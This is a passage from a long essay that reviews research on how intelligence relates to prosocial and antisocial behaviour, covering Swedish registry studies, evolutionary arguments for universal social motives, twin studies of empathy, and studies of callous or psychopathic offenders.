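The pattern reverses when people play only once. About half of people cooperate in an anonymous one-shot game, even though it costs them money. *Intelligent people defect more in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma game* reports that more intelligent people cooperate less often. The researchers reason that human brains evolved where choices were seldom anonymous, and that more intelligent people more easily grasp that this game is different. On that account, intelligence helps people see when a social habit no longer benefits them, and their partners end up worse off when they drop it.

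Results from other games are mixed. In the dictator game, one player decides how much money to give to another, who has no say. *An inquiry into the relationship between intelligence and prosocial behavior* (Elinder and Erixson, 2023) reviews experiments with games of this general kind. More intelligent people were less generous in four of the experiments it lists, more generous in three, and no different in two.

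### Donors, voters and delinquents

Real-life records are more consistent. Elinder and Erixson matched the intelligence scores of 1.2 million Swedish men born between 1951 and 1979 with official records from decades later. More than 90% of men born in those years took the test at 18 or 19, when they enlisted for military service.

Each additional standard deviation of ability was associated with a 41% higher probability of giving to charity, a 30% higher probability of voting and a 14% higher probability of having an eco-friendly car. These are relative increases, so if 10% of men at one level of ability gave, about 14% of men one standard deviation higher would. Men counted as donors if they made at least one gift of 200 kronor (about $20) between 2012 and 2015. The voting records came from the 2009 European Parliament election, in which fewer than half of Swedes voted. The patterns were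 similar among about 3,000 women who had volunteered for service.

More intelligent men may give more simply because their parents taught them to. Elinder and Erixson therefore compared the twins in each of 5,890 pairs, and the increases fell to 26% for giving, 11% for voting and 13% for cars. Upbringing and other shared background seem to explain more than half of the link with voting but very little of the link with cars. In the published version, Elinder and Erixson (2025) conclude that most of the relationship also remains after accounting for factors such as education and income.

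The twin comparison does not hold motives constant, though. Elinder and Erixson identified twins by their parents and quarter of birth, so their sample includes fraternal twins. Fraternal twins share only about half of the genes that vary between people, so the abler twin could also have inherited more empathy. Partly for this reason, the researchers adjusted for a general personality score, but that score did not measure empathy. In a smaller group of about 600 survey respondents, the abler ones described themselves as more altruistic. Stronger motives may therefore explain some of the extra giving, but the records can't show how much.

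Elinder and Erixson describe research that followed the same older Americans over time and found that they gave less to charity as their cognitive ability declined. This comes closer to separating ability from motives, because a person's character probably varies less from year to year than character varies between people. But illnesses that impair memory can also reduce concern for others, and cognitive decline makes it harder to manage money.

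According to Uppsala University's *Intelligence Linked to Behaviors That Benefit Society* (2025), the Swedish researchers also think economic incentives would do more than moral arguments to make the wider public live sustainably, because people of high ability have already changed their habits. This assumes that moral arguments are more persuasive to people of high ability, which the study's records can't confirm because they cover donations, votes and cars but not what persuaded people.

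The findings on crime are similar to those on charity. Criminologists have repeatedly found that young offenders score lower on intelligence tests than other young people, typically by about half a standard deviation, and that the gap tends to be wider on verbal tests. Police may catch less able offenders more easily, but a gap also appears when young people report their own offences. In Stanek and Ones's analysis, people with higher verbal ability described themselves as slightly less aggressive, with a correlation of .12.

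Several explanations for the verbal gap require no difference in empathy. A boy who struggles with words may find it harder to talk his way out of a fight or think a plan through before acting. He is also more likely to fail at school, which leaves him with less to lose. The dark triad results are consistent with these explanations, since intelligence was related to the impulsive and criminal side of psychopathy but not to charm and manipulation. More intelligent people therefore probably commit fewer crimes largely because they have more self-control and better prospects, though none of these studies rules out a difference in guilt.

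When researchers compare delinquents with other young people, nearly everyone in the study has a family, friends and a reputation. The prospect of losing these is much of what deters teenagers from crime.

### What the measures take for granted

A compassion questionnaire ranks people by how much compassion they feel. If everyone's compassion and scores halved, the ranking would stay the same, and so would the correlation with intelligence. The correlation therefore doesn't measure how much compassion people have. In a population of minds with no compassion, every score would be the same and no correlation could be calculated.

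People bring their ordinary social concerns into laboratory games, even though they earn money by playing. In the one-shot experiment, the researchers projected a video image of another participant to test whether it would make people more cooperative. They reasoned that the human brain would implicitly treat the choice as one that others could see. This impression of being seen could affect only players who care what others think of them or fear what others might do.

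Elinder and Erixson chose to study giving, voting and eco-friendly cars because people generally encourage them and strangers get most of the benefit. They list several explanations of why more able people might do more for others, and most of these presuppose a social motive. More able people may understand better what others need, but they will act on this only if they want to help. They can more easily replace the money they give away, so giving costs them less, but this doesn't make them want to give. Giving may advertise a person's qualities, which appeals to someone who wants admiration or can use it to get something else. More able people may also foresee that others will return the favour. A mind with no social motives could help for that reason, but it would stop helping anyone who had nothing to offer in return.

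## Do all humans have the same social motives?

The first premise of the argument is that nearly all people have some empathy, guilt, concern for status and attachment. Everyday experience supports this, but it is limited evidence because most people mainly meet others who grew up much as they did. Evolutionary biology provides a more general reason to believe it, based on how sexual reproduction shuffles genes.

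### The argument from sexual recombination

Tooby and Cosmides (1990), in *On the Universality of Human Nature and the Uniqueness of the Individual*, argue that all people have the same kind of mind, even though they differ in a great many genes. Tooby and Cosmides helped found evolutionary psychology, which explains mental traits by the problems those traits solved for our ancestors.

The argument starts with adaptations, features that evolved by natural selection because they helped our ancestors reproduce. A complex adaptation, such as an eye or a stomach, has many parts that work only in combination, and its growth depends on hundreds or thousands of genes. A child inherits a random half of each parent's genes. If two parents had genes for different designs, their children would inherit a mix of the two, and neither design would work. A complex adaptation can therefore be passed on reliably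 only if almost everyone has all the genes for it.

Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Psychological Unity of Humankind*, puts numbers on this. Suppose an adaptation needs six genes, and one person in ten has each of them. The chance that someone has all six is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. Someone who has one of the genes has only a 1 in 100,000 chance of having the other five, so natural selection hardly favours it. The same sum shows how common the genes must be before most people have a working set:

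| Share of people with each gene | Chance of a full set of 6 | Chance of a full set of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in a million | practically zero |
| 90% | 53% | about 1 in 38,000 |
| 99% | 94% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% |

According to Yudkowsky, complex adaptations arise one gene at a time. Gene A spreads because it is useful by itself, then gene B spreads because it is useful to people who have A, and so on.

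This leaves plenty of room for differences of degree. Stomachs vary in size, shape and acidity but share a basic design. Tooby and Cosmides suppose that, similarly, everyone has a mechanism for aggression but some people are more easily provoked. They think a person is about as likely to lack such a "mental organ" entirely as to lack a pancreas or a spleen.

### How well does the argument hold up?

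A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay correctly objected that gene B can spread when only 20% of people have gene A. If B gives people who also have A 1% more children and does nothing for anyone else, its average advantage is 0.2%, and it will spread about five times more slowly than if everyone had A. So Yudkowsky was too strict in requiring A to be nearly universal first. But the objection is strongest for pairs of genes that do no harm when separate. If B gives people without A just 0.3% fewer children, its average effect is slightly negative and it will tend to die out. And if a gene needs five partners, each found in 20% of people, only one carrier in 3,125 has all five.

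Selection can also maintain several types at once. A cheat does well in a trusting community, but as cheats multiply, people become wary and cheating stops being an advantage. The population may settle at a stable minority of cheats. Another commenter gave the example of the cuttlefish *Sepia apama*, in which some males mimic females.

Tooby and Cosmides accept that selection can do this, but they argue that the types cannot differ by a whole suite of genes, because reproduction would break up the suite. Instead, everyone must carry the genes for every type, and a single gene or a cue from the environment must select among them. Sex works like this in humans, with a gene on the Y chromosome as the switch. They don't rule out genetic switches for personality, but they expect cues to be more common, since a gene commits someone to a strategy at conception, before there is any information about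 their circumstances.

This is a large concession because people can carry the genes for a trait without having the trait. Men, for example, carry nearly all the genes for a womb but do not have one. Similarly, if a switch turned off empathy in a minority of people, they would carry the genes for empathy without having the motive, and the argument from recombination would still be sound.

A third commenter, using pity as an example, wrote that everyone may share the capacity for it, but how much people feel varies greatly and some feel none, so we can learn nothing from the supposed unity of humankind. That conclusion goes too far, because if Tooby and Cosmides are right, no sizeable group of people has a complex set of motives that the rest of humanity lacks the genes for. But the commenter has found a gap between the theory and the premise. The theory is about the design of the motives,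 whereas S in the equation for moral behaviour stands for their strength. Someone who feels pity only in response to extreme suffering has the standard design, but their S is near zero on most days.

The same commenter thought that long-separated populations had very likely evolved different temperaments. Tooby and Cosmides allow for small differences of this kind, for example in how easily people become angry. They also cite estimates that 85% of human genetic variation lies within local groups and only 7% between the groups people call races. These figures make fundamental differences in design between populations implausible, but they don't rule out small differences in averages.

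A more basic criticism, which applies to evolutionary psychology in general, is that some social motives might be largely learned, whereas the argument covers only complex adaptations. If people learn guilt from their parents and neighbours, it will be universal only if every society teaches it. Tooby and Cosmides held that a mind with only general-purpose procedures could not produce adaptive behaviour. Part of their evidence was that AI programs of the time needed elaborate built-in procedures just to move half a dozen blocks. That evidence is much weaker now that machines have mastered far harder tasks with general learning methods.

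Yudkowsky also appeals to the anthropologist Donald Brown's list of human universals, psychological traits so common that anthropologists hardly bother to report them. People in a newly discovered tribe will probably tell stories, make promises and become sexually jealous. However, the list describes cultures, so it is weaker evidence about individuals. A society can have the custom of promising even if some of its members feel no desire to keep their word.

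### How much does empathy vary?

The main evidence on why people differ in empathy comes from twin studies. Researchers compare identical twins with fraternal twins to estimate heritability, the share of the differences between people that is associated with genetic differences. Abramson, Uzefovsky and colleagues (2020) pooled these studies in *The genetic and environmental origins of emotional and cognitive empathy* and found a heritability of 48% for emotional empathy, which is sharing what others feel, and 27% for cognitive empathy, which is understanding what they feel. Emotional empathy is more relevant here because a skilled manipulator needs to understand other people's feelings but doesn't need to share them.

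Differences in social motives begin early. For *The developmental origins of a disposition toward empathy* (2008), researchers watched 409 pairs of young twins while their mothers and the examiners pretended to be in pain. Children showed more concern as they grew from 14 to 36 months, and those who showed more than others at one age tended to do so at other ages. As the children grew older, genes explained more of the differences between them, and the shared home explained less.

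High heritability does not mean that some people lack the genes for empathy. As Lewontin pointed out, an analysis of differences cannot reveal the influence of genes that everyone shares. Tooby and Cosmides give the example of leg number, which is in our genes but has a heritability of zero because almost everyone is born with two legs. The 48% figure therefore does not show how much empathy everyone has in common.

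Self-reported empathy varies widely. *Genome-wide analyses of self-reported empathy* (Warrier, Toro and colleagues, 2018) reports questionnaire scores from 46,861 customers of the genetics company 23andMe. The average was 46.4 out of 80, with a standard deviation of 13.7, so about two thirds of people scored between 0.7 and 1.3 times the average. Women averaged 50.4 and men 41.9. These ratios don't show how much more empathy one person has than another, because a score of zero doesn't mean no empathy. The questionnaire also mixes questions about sharing feelings with questions about understanding them.

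Warrier and colleagues also searched nearly 10 million genetic variants for links with the scores. No single variant passed their threshold for significance, although common variants together accounted for about 11% of the differences in scores. Personality traits generally follow this pattern. In *Personality Genomics*, Schwaba, Nivard and colleagues (2025) describe thousands of variants with tiny effects and report that almost none of the early claims about individual personality genes held up. In *The Genetic Architecture of Self-Reported Psychopathy in Adults*, Tubbs, Mallard and colleagues (2026) report that even psychopathy seems to be a matter of degree in the general population.

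This is roughly what we would expect if people share a design and differ in how strongly it operates. It counts against a common genetic switch for empathy, but not against a rare one, because Warrier and colleagues left out variants with a frequency below 1%. They also studied only people of mainly European ancestry. The questionnaires may not carry over to other languages and cultures, where Schwaba and colleagues note that researchers often find personality traits group together differently.

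### Do people everywhere feel guilt and shame?

*The Origins of Jewish Guilt* reports that most anthropologists would now agree that culture constructs emotions. It also gives the biological reply, that people in all cultures express and recognise anger, fear, sadness and happiness in similar ways. Guilt is not on that list and has no clear facial expression of its own, so researchers have to infer it from what people do.

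*The expression of self-conscious emotions and their motivational and communicative function*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which the experimenter hands children aged two to four a treasured teddy bear rigged so that its arm falls off. Only some of the children own up and try to mend it. The review says that researchers have seen similar behaviour at 18 months. But it describes these children as coming from Western countries, so their behaviour can't settle whether guilt is universal.

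The best test across countries is *Guilt drives prosociality across 20 countries* (Molho, Soraperra and colleagues, 2025). Nearly 8,000 people divided real money between themselves and anonymous strangers. They could choose an option that benefited them and hurt the stranger, or a fairer one that left them with slightly less. Some learned how their choice would affect the stranger, while others could choose not to find out.

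Across the countries, people were more generous when they had the information than when they could avoid it. Someone who cared only about money would have taken the selfish option in both cases. Some people apparently preferred not to know, which makes sense only if knowing would have bothered them. Empathy or a belief in fairness could produce the same result, but people more prone to guilt also responded more to the information, which suggests that guilt was at least part of the reason.

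The strength of the effect varied from place to place, and Molho calls the reasons an open question. A difference between group averages also does not show that every participant felt guilty. AlphaGalileo's *Guilt makes us more prosocial* describes guilt as the strongest motive for generosity in every country, but the experiment compared it only with shame before strangers. Being watched by strangers made almost no difference, though Molho thinks an audience that could later affect someone's reputation might matter much more.

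Shame overlaps with both guilt and concern for status, since it includes pain at losing the good opinion of others. In *Cross-cultural invariances in the architecture of shame*, Sznycer, Xygalatas and colleagues (2018) studied shame outside the industrial societies that supply most psychological data. They recruited 899 people in 15 small communities, including Shuar foragers and gardeners in the Amazon, herders in Siberia and fishing villagers in Japan. One group in each community rated how badly they would think of a person in each of 12 situations, such as stealing from neighbours or being lazy. A separate group rated how ashamed they would feel in that person's place.

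The two sets of ratings matched closely, with a correlation across situations that averaged .84 and was at least .69 in every community. Shame in one community also correlated with the judgments of people in the other 14, at .69 on average. Communities did not agree more when they were close together or had similar languages or religions. These results make it unlikely that shame is an arbitrary local custom.

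Sznycer and colleagues chose situations that they expected to matter everywhere, and described them in general terms. They acknowledge that people in different societies would agree less about offences specific to one place. *The Shame System Operates With High Precision* similarly warns that the agreement it found between Americans and Indians might depend on things familiar to both groups, such as libraries.

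The correlations also come from community averages, so a few people in each village who feel no shame would barely affect them. As with compassion scores, halving everyone's ratings would not change the correlations. The study is therefore good evidence that the same things cause shame in different places, but weak evidence about how much shame each person feels.

Some of the situations, such as being ugly, had nothing to do with morality. Shame deters people from whatever their neighbours look down on, which includes theft in all these communities but could include kindness to outsiders in others.

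### Does everyone care about status?

In their 2015 review, *Is the Desire for Status a Fundamental Human Motive?*, Anderson, Hildreth and Howland define status as the respect, admiration and voluntary deference that people receive from others, so a bully whom people obey out of fear has power but not status. They count a motive as fundamental only if it affects people's well-being, drives a wide range of behaviour, exists independently of other motives and operates in everyone. They conclude that the desire for status meets all four conditions.

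Fairly good evidence suggests that concern for status is separate from the wish to belong. People with more status tended to be happier and to have higher self-esteem even when researchers controlled for how well others accepted them. People also protect their status in ways that could lose them friends, for example by refusing to ask for help.

Anderson and colleagues admit that there is little cross-cultural research on universality. Their broadest evidence is a survey in which feeling respected predicted well-being across 123 countries. But respect brings people help and opportunities, so it could make them happier even if they don't want it for its own sake. In a more direct test, people in five countries were willing to give up money for applause, though the amount varied by country. Sznycer, Xygalatas and colleagues (2018) conclude in *Invariances in the architecture of pride across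 small-scale societies* that pride, which rewards people for gaining the regard of others, develops the same functional design everywhere.

Some psychologists don't consider the desire for status fundamental, and several well-known lists of basic human motives leave it out. The dispute is mainly about whether the desire comes from a deeper need. That matters less here, because if nearly everyone wants to be respected, the people in studies of intelligence share that motive whatever its source.

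People seek status in ways that depend on what those around them admire. In one study that Anderson and colleagues review, people in the United States sought it by showing competence, while Latin Americans emphasised generosity. The same desire can lead to violence. Researchers in Detroit found that threats to status were the most common trigger of killings between men, often in quarrels over something as trivial as a pool table. People in two societies could therefore care equally about status but behave quite differently.

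### Attachment and early deprivation

Babies who have formed an attachment seek out a particular person when they are frightened. The psychologist Mary Ainsworth observed this in Ugandan villages in the 1950s, and later devised a test in which a parent briefly leaves a one-year-old in an unfamiliar room and then returns. Most children go to the parent and calm down, and psychologists call them secure. Others avoid the parent or stay upset. Psychologists call these children insecure, though most of them are also attached, if less comfortably. In 1988 Marinus van IJzendoorn and Pieter Kroonenberg pooled nearly 2,000 of these tests from eight countries. Secure attachment was the most common kind in each country, and children differed more within countries than between them.

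The eight countries were mostly rich and Western. Critics such as the psychologist Heidi Keller add that the test suits households where one or two adults do most of the childcare, whereas in many farming communities many relatives share it. This is a good reason not to treat one style of attachment as the healthy one everywhere, but a weaker reason to doubt that infants become attached, since a child can be attached to several people.

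Severe neglect is a harder test of universality. In Romania, many children spent their first years in institutions where staff worked in shifts and had little time for any one child. The Bucharest Early Intervention Project studied 136 of these children. At the start, very few of them had a fully formed attachment to any caregiver, while all the children in a comparison group living with their families did. The researchers then randomly assigned half of the 136 to foster families. At three and a half years old, about half of the fostered children had a secure attachment, compared with fewer than a fifth of those who received the usual care and about two thirds of children who had never lived in an institution.

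The recovery suggests that many of these children had the capacity for attachment all along and lacked someone to attach to. This fits Tooby and Cosmides's account, in which genes build an adaptation only with the help of conditions that were reliably present in the past. For human infants, those conditions included a familiar caregiver. Almost everyone in a typical study of intelligence had one, so upbringing is part of what the participants share.

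### In what sense are the motives constant?

The evidence supports a more qualified version of the first premise. Under ordinary conditions, nearly all people develop similarly designed social motives, but the strength of these motives varies a good deal, and a few people may partly or entirely lack some of them. The case for similar design is strongest for attachment and shame. Fewer studies support it for guilt, and much of the evidence on concern for status is indirect.

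The hidden constant is therefore only roughly constant. This is what lets researchers look for an interaction at all.

A single number for social motives also looks too crude. Someone with little empathy may still care intensely about status. If S₁ to S₄ stand for the strength of the four motives, each with its own interaction with intelligence, the slope becomes

b + d₁S₁ + d₂S₂ + d₃S₃ + d₄S₄

The effect of intelligence is b + d₁ + d₂ + d₃ + d₄ for a typical person, with every S equal to 1, and b + d₂ + d₃ + d₄ for someone who lacks only empathy. Subtracting the second from the first gives d₁, the part that depends on empathy, but not b, the effect of intelligence in a mind with none of the four motives.

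If researchers could find one group of people without empathy, another without guilt, and so on, they could estimate how much each motive contributes and subtract all the contributions to get b. But this works only if the motives can't substitute for one another. Suppose that either guilt or concern for status is enough to make clever people use their foresight honestly. People who lacked only one of these motives would then behave normally because of the other. Researchers who studied each group separately would conclude that neither motive mattered, and would wrongly expect a mind with neither to behave normally too.

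## Does intelligence act differently in people with little empathy or guilt?

Some people have much less empathy or guilt than others, so researchers can partly test premise 2, that the effect of intelligence on conduct may depend on the social motives. Intelligence should improve these people's conduct as much as anyone's if the additive model is right, but less if the interacting model is right, in which case it might even make them behave worse.

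Most of the research concerns callous-unemotional traits, a tendency in young people to show little guilt, empathy or emotion. In adults, researchers usually study psychopathy, which is broader. Hervey Cleckley, the psychiatrist whose 1941 book shaped the modern idea of psychopathy, thought that psychopaths were typically intelligent, but later evidence suggests otherwise. *Examining the association between childhood cognitive ability and psychopathic traits* (Kavish, Bergstrøm and colleagues, 2020) found that London boys with lower test scores at age 8 were slightly more callous at 48. *Callous–Unemotional Traits and Intelligence in Children with Externalizing Behavioral Problems* (Fantozzi, Muratori and colleagues, 2022) found that, among Italian children with behavioural problems, those who were more callous had poorer verbal comprehension. But, like the dark triad results, these correlations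 don't show how intelligence affects the behaviour of callous people.

### A hundred boys in detention

Muñoz, Frick and colleagues (2008), in *Verbal Ability and Delinquency*, tested this in 100 boys aged 13 to 18 at an American juvenile detention centre. Each boy took a vocabulary test, answered questions about his own callousness (such as whether he felt bad or guilty) and reported which illegal acts he had committed. The researchers then split the boys at the median on callousness and again on vocabulary, which gave four groups with these average offence scores:

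| Callousness | Vocabulary | Boys | Violent offences | Non-violent offences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | Lower | 30 | 2.40 | 6.13 |
| Lower | Higher | 25 | 1.92 | 10.76 |
| Higher | Lower | 21 | 2.05 | 8.62 |
| Higher | Higher | 24 | 2.88 | 12.38 |

Boys with better vocabularies reported less violence if they were less callous, but more if they were more callous. The more callous boys with better vocabularies reported the most violence of the four groups. The interacting model predicts this pattern if the callous boys' motives were weak enough for the slope to change sign.

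The evidence for this interaction is fragile, however. It only just passed the usual threshold for significance (F(1,96) = 4.13), and it accounted for about 4% of the variation in violence that callousness and vocabulary had not explained separately (partial eta squared = .04). Neither the fall in violence among the less callous boys nor the rise among the more callous ones is large enough by itself to rule out chance. There was no interaction for non-violent offences or for age at first arrest, the only one of the three outcomes that came from official records.

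In a footnote, Muñoz and colleagues report that they repeated the analysis using the boys' exact scores instead of splitting the boys into halves. The interaction with callousness then explained at most 2% of the variation and was never significant. They preferred the halves partly because psychopathic youths might be a distinct type. If psychopathy is a matter of degree, as the recent genetic research suggests, splitting the boys at the median loses information.

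The boys also played a computer game in which a fictitious opponent taunted them and took away their points, while sensors on their fingers measured changes in sweating, a sign of emotional arousal. The callous boys with better vocabularies reacted least to the harshest taunts. They may therefore have had even weaker emotions than the other callous boys, and those weaker emotions, rather than their verbal ability, might explain their greater violence.

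### Studies that point the same way

Muñoz and colleagues describe two earlier findings of this kind. In 2005 Johansson and Kerr reported that the psychopathic adult prisoners with the highest IQs, especially verbal IQs, had the most serious criminal histories, including violence. Among the other prisoners, those with high IQs had the fewest problems.

Lahey and colleagues (1995) followed children with behaviour problems for four years, starting when they were 7 to 12. In most families, the problems of more intelligent children were less likely to persist. But if a biological parent had a history of antisocial personality disorder, a lasting pattern of disregard for other people's rights, the problems of more intelligent children were more likely to persist. This evidence is indirect because a parent's diagnosis does not show how much empathy the child has. The diagnosis could also affect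 the child through genes or home life.

A much larger study used data from a project that followed 1,354 serious young offenders in Philadelphia and Phoenix. Hampton, Drabick and Steinberg (2014) found that youths with both relatively high psychopathy scores and relatively high IQs offended the most, according to Palo Alto University's *IQ Moderates the Relation between Psychopathy and Juvenile Offending*. A year later, Baskin-Sommers and colleagues reported a similar result for violence among 1,170 boys from the same project. Instead of IQ, they measured executive function, the mental skills people use to plan and hold back impulses.

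Anderson, Hawes and Snow (2022), in *Oral language skills, callous and unemotional traits and high-risk patterns*, suspected that results conflict because there are two kinds of callous youth. Some are anxious and more likely to have suffered severe maltreatment, which may explain much of their behaviour. Others have little anxiety and pay less attention to signs of distress, and researchers think their callousness has more to do with how their brains developed. If so, the second group is probably the better test of what intelligence does when empathy is weak.

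The researchers gave language tests to 81 young male offenders in Australia and counted their violent offences in official records. Among callous offenders with little anxiety, those with better language skills averaged 5.2 violent offences and those with poorer skills averaged 0.5. Among anxious callous offenders, those with better skills averaged 3.2 and those with poorer skills averaged 4.6, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

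A test of understanding sarcasm gave a different result. Among callous offenders with little anxiety, those who did well on the test had committed their first offence about 17 months earlier. Among offenders who were not callous, those who did well had started about 14 months later.

These differences are large, but the groups are tiny. The comparison of 5.2 with 0.5 involves groups of 12 and 9 boys, and one group in the sarcasm analysis had only 6. The study also did not find half of the pattern from the earlier American study, in which better language skills went with less violence among offenders who were not callous.

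### Studies that find no interaction, or the reverse

Other studies of young people have not found that callousness changes the effect of intelligence. Anderson, Hawes and Snow cite *Heartless and cunning?* (Allen, Briskman and colleagues, 2013), a study of 361 participants aged 9 to 18, as finding no such interaction. *Cognitive Ability and Psychopathic Traits* (McKenzie and Lee, 2015), a study of 221 children aged 6 to 9, found that intelligence interacted with narcissism instead. Narcissistic children had more behaviour problems than others, and the difference was greatest among those with high IQs. To avoid relying on one person's opinion, McKenzie and Lee compared parents' ratings of a child's personality with teachers' ratings of the child's behaviour, and vice versa. In their study of detained boys, Muñoz and colleagues had found an interaction with callousness but none with narcissism.

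For her doctoral dissertation, *Examination of the Successful Psychopathy Conceptualization in Youth with Callous-Unemotional Traits* (2016), Tina Wall Myers followed about 1,200 boys for two years after their first official offence. Among the callous boys, the more intelligent reported more physical aggression. But intelligence and callousness did not interact in predicting arrests or the violent and non-violent crimes that boys reported. Intelligence also did not help callous boys more than others to earn higher wages, keep a job or take part in school activities.

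Myers ran 33 tests for interactions of this general kind, so she could expect one or two significant results by chance. She found two, for physical aggression and total aggression, which are nearly the same measure. Neither was significant when she stopped adjusting for the time boys had spent locked up.

Three years earlier, she had led a study that suggested the opposite. Wall, Sellbom and Goodwin (2013), in *Examination of Intelligence as a Compensatory Factor in Non-Criminal Psychopathy*, asked 372 American undergraduates, three quarters of them women, about 16 kinds of crime. The most common was driving while drunk or high. Students with more psychopathic traits reported more crime, but this link was weaker among more intelligent students. Those who scored high on both reported less crime than the researchers would otherwise have expected.

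This result came mostly from a trait called fearless dominance, which combines social confidence, a taste for risk and calmness under stress. The trait closest to low empathy, coldheartedness, did not interact with intelligence. For selfish and impulsive students, better abstract reasoning even went with a stronger link to crime. So the study is good evidence against the idea that intelligence makes every kind of psychopathic person more dangerous, but we can learn little from it about intelligence in people who lack empathy. The researchers also fitted 12 models without correcting for the number of tests.

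One explanation for the students' behaviour, which Myers takes from Gao and Raine (2010), is that intelligent psychopathic people see how a crime could hurt them and avoid it out of self-interest. A selfish player in a repeated prisoner's dilemma cooperates for much the same reason. But intelligence might also change how people harm others without making them harm others less. Myers cites research in which professionals with psychopathic traits embezzled money or lied about other people. In a 1977 study that Wall and colleagues describe, Cathy Widom recruited psychopathic people through newspaper advertisements. They were more intelligent than the psychopaths usually found in prison samples, and had been arrested about as often but convicted less. Researchers who counted only convictions could mistake skill at avoiding punishment for good behaviour.

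In the most recent test, *Does Executive Functioning Moderate the Association Between Psychopathic Traits and Antisocial Behavior in Youth?*, Joseph and Waschbusch (2025) reanalysed data from 1,330 participants in the Philadelphia and Phoenix project. They measured executive function with the Stroop task, in which people name the colour of the ink while ignoring a word that spells a different colour. They had predicted that psychopathic youths with better executive function would offend more, but found no interaction between psychopathic traits and executive function for violence. For property crime, executive function interacted only with the impulsive, rule-breaking side of psychopathy, and youths who combined these traits with weaker executive function offended most. This is the opposite of the prediction, although it makes sense that self-control would matter most to people with strong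 impulses.

### Do samples, measures or chance explain the conflict?

Three of these results come from the same project, so they are not three independent findings. They also show how much the results depend on the choice of measures. Baskin-Sommers and colleagues studied boys and counted how many kinds of offence they committed. Joseph and Waschbusch included girls, counted how often each person had offended in the previous six months and adjusted for many more background factors. One of these factors was consideration for others, which overlaps with empathy, so it is unclear what their measure of callousness still captures after the adjustment.

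The results may also depend on who is studied. Callous students have stayed out of trouble well enough to reach university, whereas boys in detention have all come to the attention of the police. Among the detained boys, those with better vocabularies reported more non-violent crime whether or not they were callous, which is the reverse of what researchers usually find among young people. Perhaps clever boys escape arrest for minor offences, so those who are detained have done more. But this can explain why the link between vocabulary and violence depended on callousness only if clever, callous boys are especially likely to escape arrest.

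Myers suggests that callous boys with high IQs might be better at avoiding the police, which would explain why interactions have appeared mostly in self-reports. Her own results don't support this well, because crimes the police never discovered should still appear in boys' confidential reports, and she found no interaction there either. The Australian study also found its interaction in official records of violence.

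Chance is a serious possible explanation for these results. Wall and colleagues note that, in reviews of ordinary regression studies, a typical interaction explains only 0.1% to 0.3% of the variation in an outcome. A study would need about 2,600 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an interaction that explains 0.3%, and the largest of these studies had roughly half that many. Small studies can easily miss a real interaction, and those that do find one tend to overestimate its size. Researchers may also be more willing to publish a study that finds an interaction than one that doesn't.

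The studies of offenders still slightly favour an interaction between intelligence and callousness. Several found that among callous or psychopathic offenders, the more intelligent tended to behave worse, and none found that intelligence restrained callous offenders more than others. It therefore seems somewhat more likely than not that callousness weakens the benefit of intelligence among offenders. It is much less certain that intelligence makes callous people behave worse, and the evidence from students gives no reason to expect this outside the justice system.

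### What happens when a brain injury damages social conduct?

All these studies compare different people, who may also differ in upbringing, schooling and much else. Brain injuries let researchers compare the same person before and after a change. The best-known case is EVR, a man Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described in 1985. He was a successful accountant with a family when he had surgery for a brain tumour at 35. The operation damaged his ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a lower, central part of the front of the brain that helps connect emotions with decisions.

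EVR still scored well above average on intelligence tests, but he went into business with a man of doubtful reputation, went bankrupt, lost several jobs and got divorced. He could spend hours deciding where to eat dinner. He often failed to act responsibly even though he knew what a responsible person would do. When Saver and Damasio tested him for a 1991 paper, he could suggest sensible ways of handling social problems, predict their consequences and reason normally about moral dilemmas.

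EVR's case shows that someone can keep a high IQ and a good understanding of right and wrong while behaving much less responsibly. But he damaged his own interests at least as much as other people's, which a cold, efficient egoist would not do. The damage suggests that he had lost some practical planning skill that the tests did not measure, and had probably become less intelligent in Bostrom's sense. His case therefore can't show how an unimpaired planner would behave without guilt or empathy.

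Injuries in infancy seem to harm moral development more than later injuries do. Steven Anderson and colleagues (1999) described two young adults with damage to the prefrontal cortex, one from a road accident at 15 months and the other from the removal of a tumour at 3 months. Both had normal intelligence and grew up in stable homes, with siblings who had no similar problems. They lied, stole, attacked people and showed little remorse, and both were neglectful parents. Unlike EVR, they also reasoned poorly about moral dilemmas, mostly in terms of avoiding punishment.

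EVR may have differed because he had 35 years to learn social rules before his injury, whereas these two had to learn them with damaged brains. If so, normal intelligence and a good home are not always enough for a child to learn morality. Two cases are too few to establish this, especially because such injuries can also affect self-control and the ability to learn from mistakes.

In the equation for moral behaviour, these patients have a lower S but about the same tested I. Their worse conduct is evidence that social motives matter at a given level of intelligence, but it does not show whether more intelligent patients behave better or worse than less intelligent ones. To find out, researchers would need to compare many people with similar injuries and different IQs.

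### Does reasoning do more in people with strong empathy?

If the interacting model is right, intelligence should also improve conduct more in people with unusually strong social motives. Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning and empathy are not competing but complementary features of altruism*, compared two exceptionally generous groups with 176 ordinary people. The first group was 119 effective altruists, members of a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping that do the most good. The second was 65 people who had donated a kidney or other tissue to a stranger.

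Effective altruists reported giving 15.6% of their income to charity and organ donors 10.5%, compared with 3.7% for the ordinary group. Organ donors scored higher than ordinary people on several measures of empathy, and effective altruists scored higher on several measures of reasoning. Since both groups were generous, neither exceptional empathy nor exceptional reasoning seems necessary for great generosity.

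Law and colleagues tested whether reasoning and empathy interact, but only as an exploratory analysis. They ran 21 tests, one for each of seven outcomes in each of the three groups, and found five significant interactions, compared with about one expected by chance alone.

The clearest example was in the ordinary group, for how much priority people gave to effectiveness when helping others. Among people with little empathy, better reasoners gave it less priority, and among people with a lot of empathy, better reasoners gave it more. The slope changed sign, as it does in the interacting model. However, the outcome was agreement with statements about effectiveness, and a kind person could reject those statements.

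Of the other four interactions, two fit the interacting model's prediction that reasoning and empathy strengthen each other. In the other two, reasoning and empathy worked more like substitutes. For example, when effective altruists divided resources between more and less effective charities, empathy mattered most for the weaker reasoners. The same analyses found that, among both effective altruists and ordinary people, better reasoners gave a smaller share of their income to charity. This need not contradict the Swedish records, which showed whether men gave but not what share of their income they gave.

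The reasoning score combined a test of common reasoning errors with questions about how much people enjoyed thinking and how open they were to changing their minds, so it was not an IQ score. The two altruistic groups also contain only people who had already done something unusually generous. An organ donor with little empathy presumably had some other strong reason to donate, which could make empathy and reasoning look more like substitutes among donors than they are in the wider population.

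### Why none of these people are at zero

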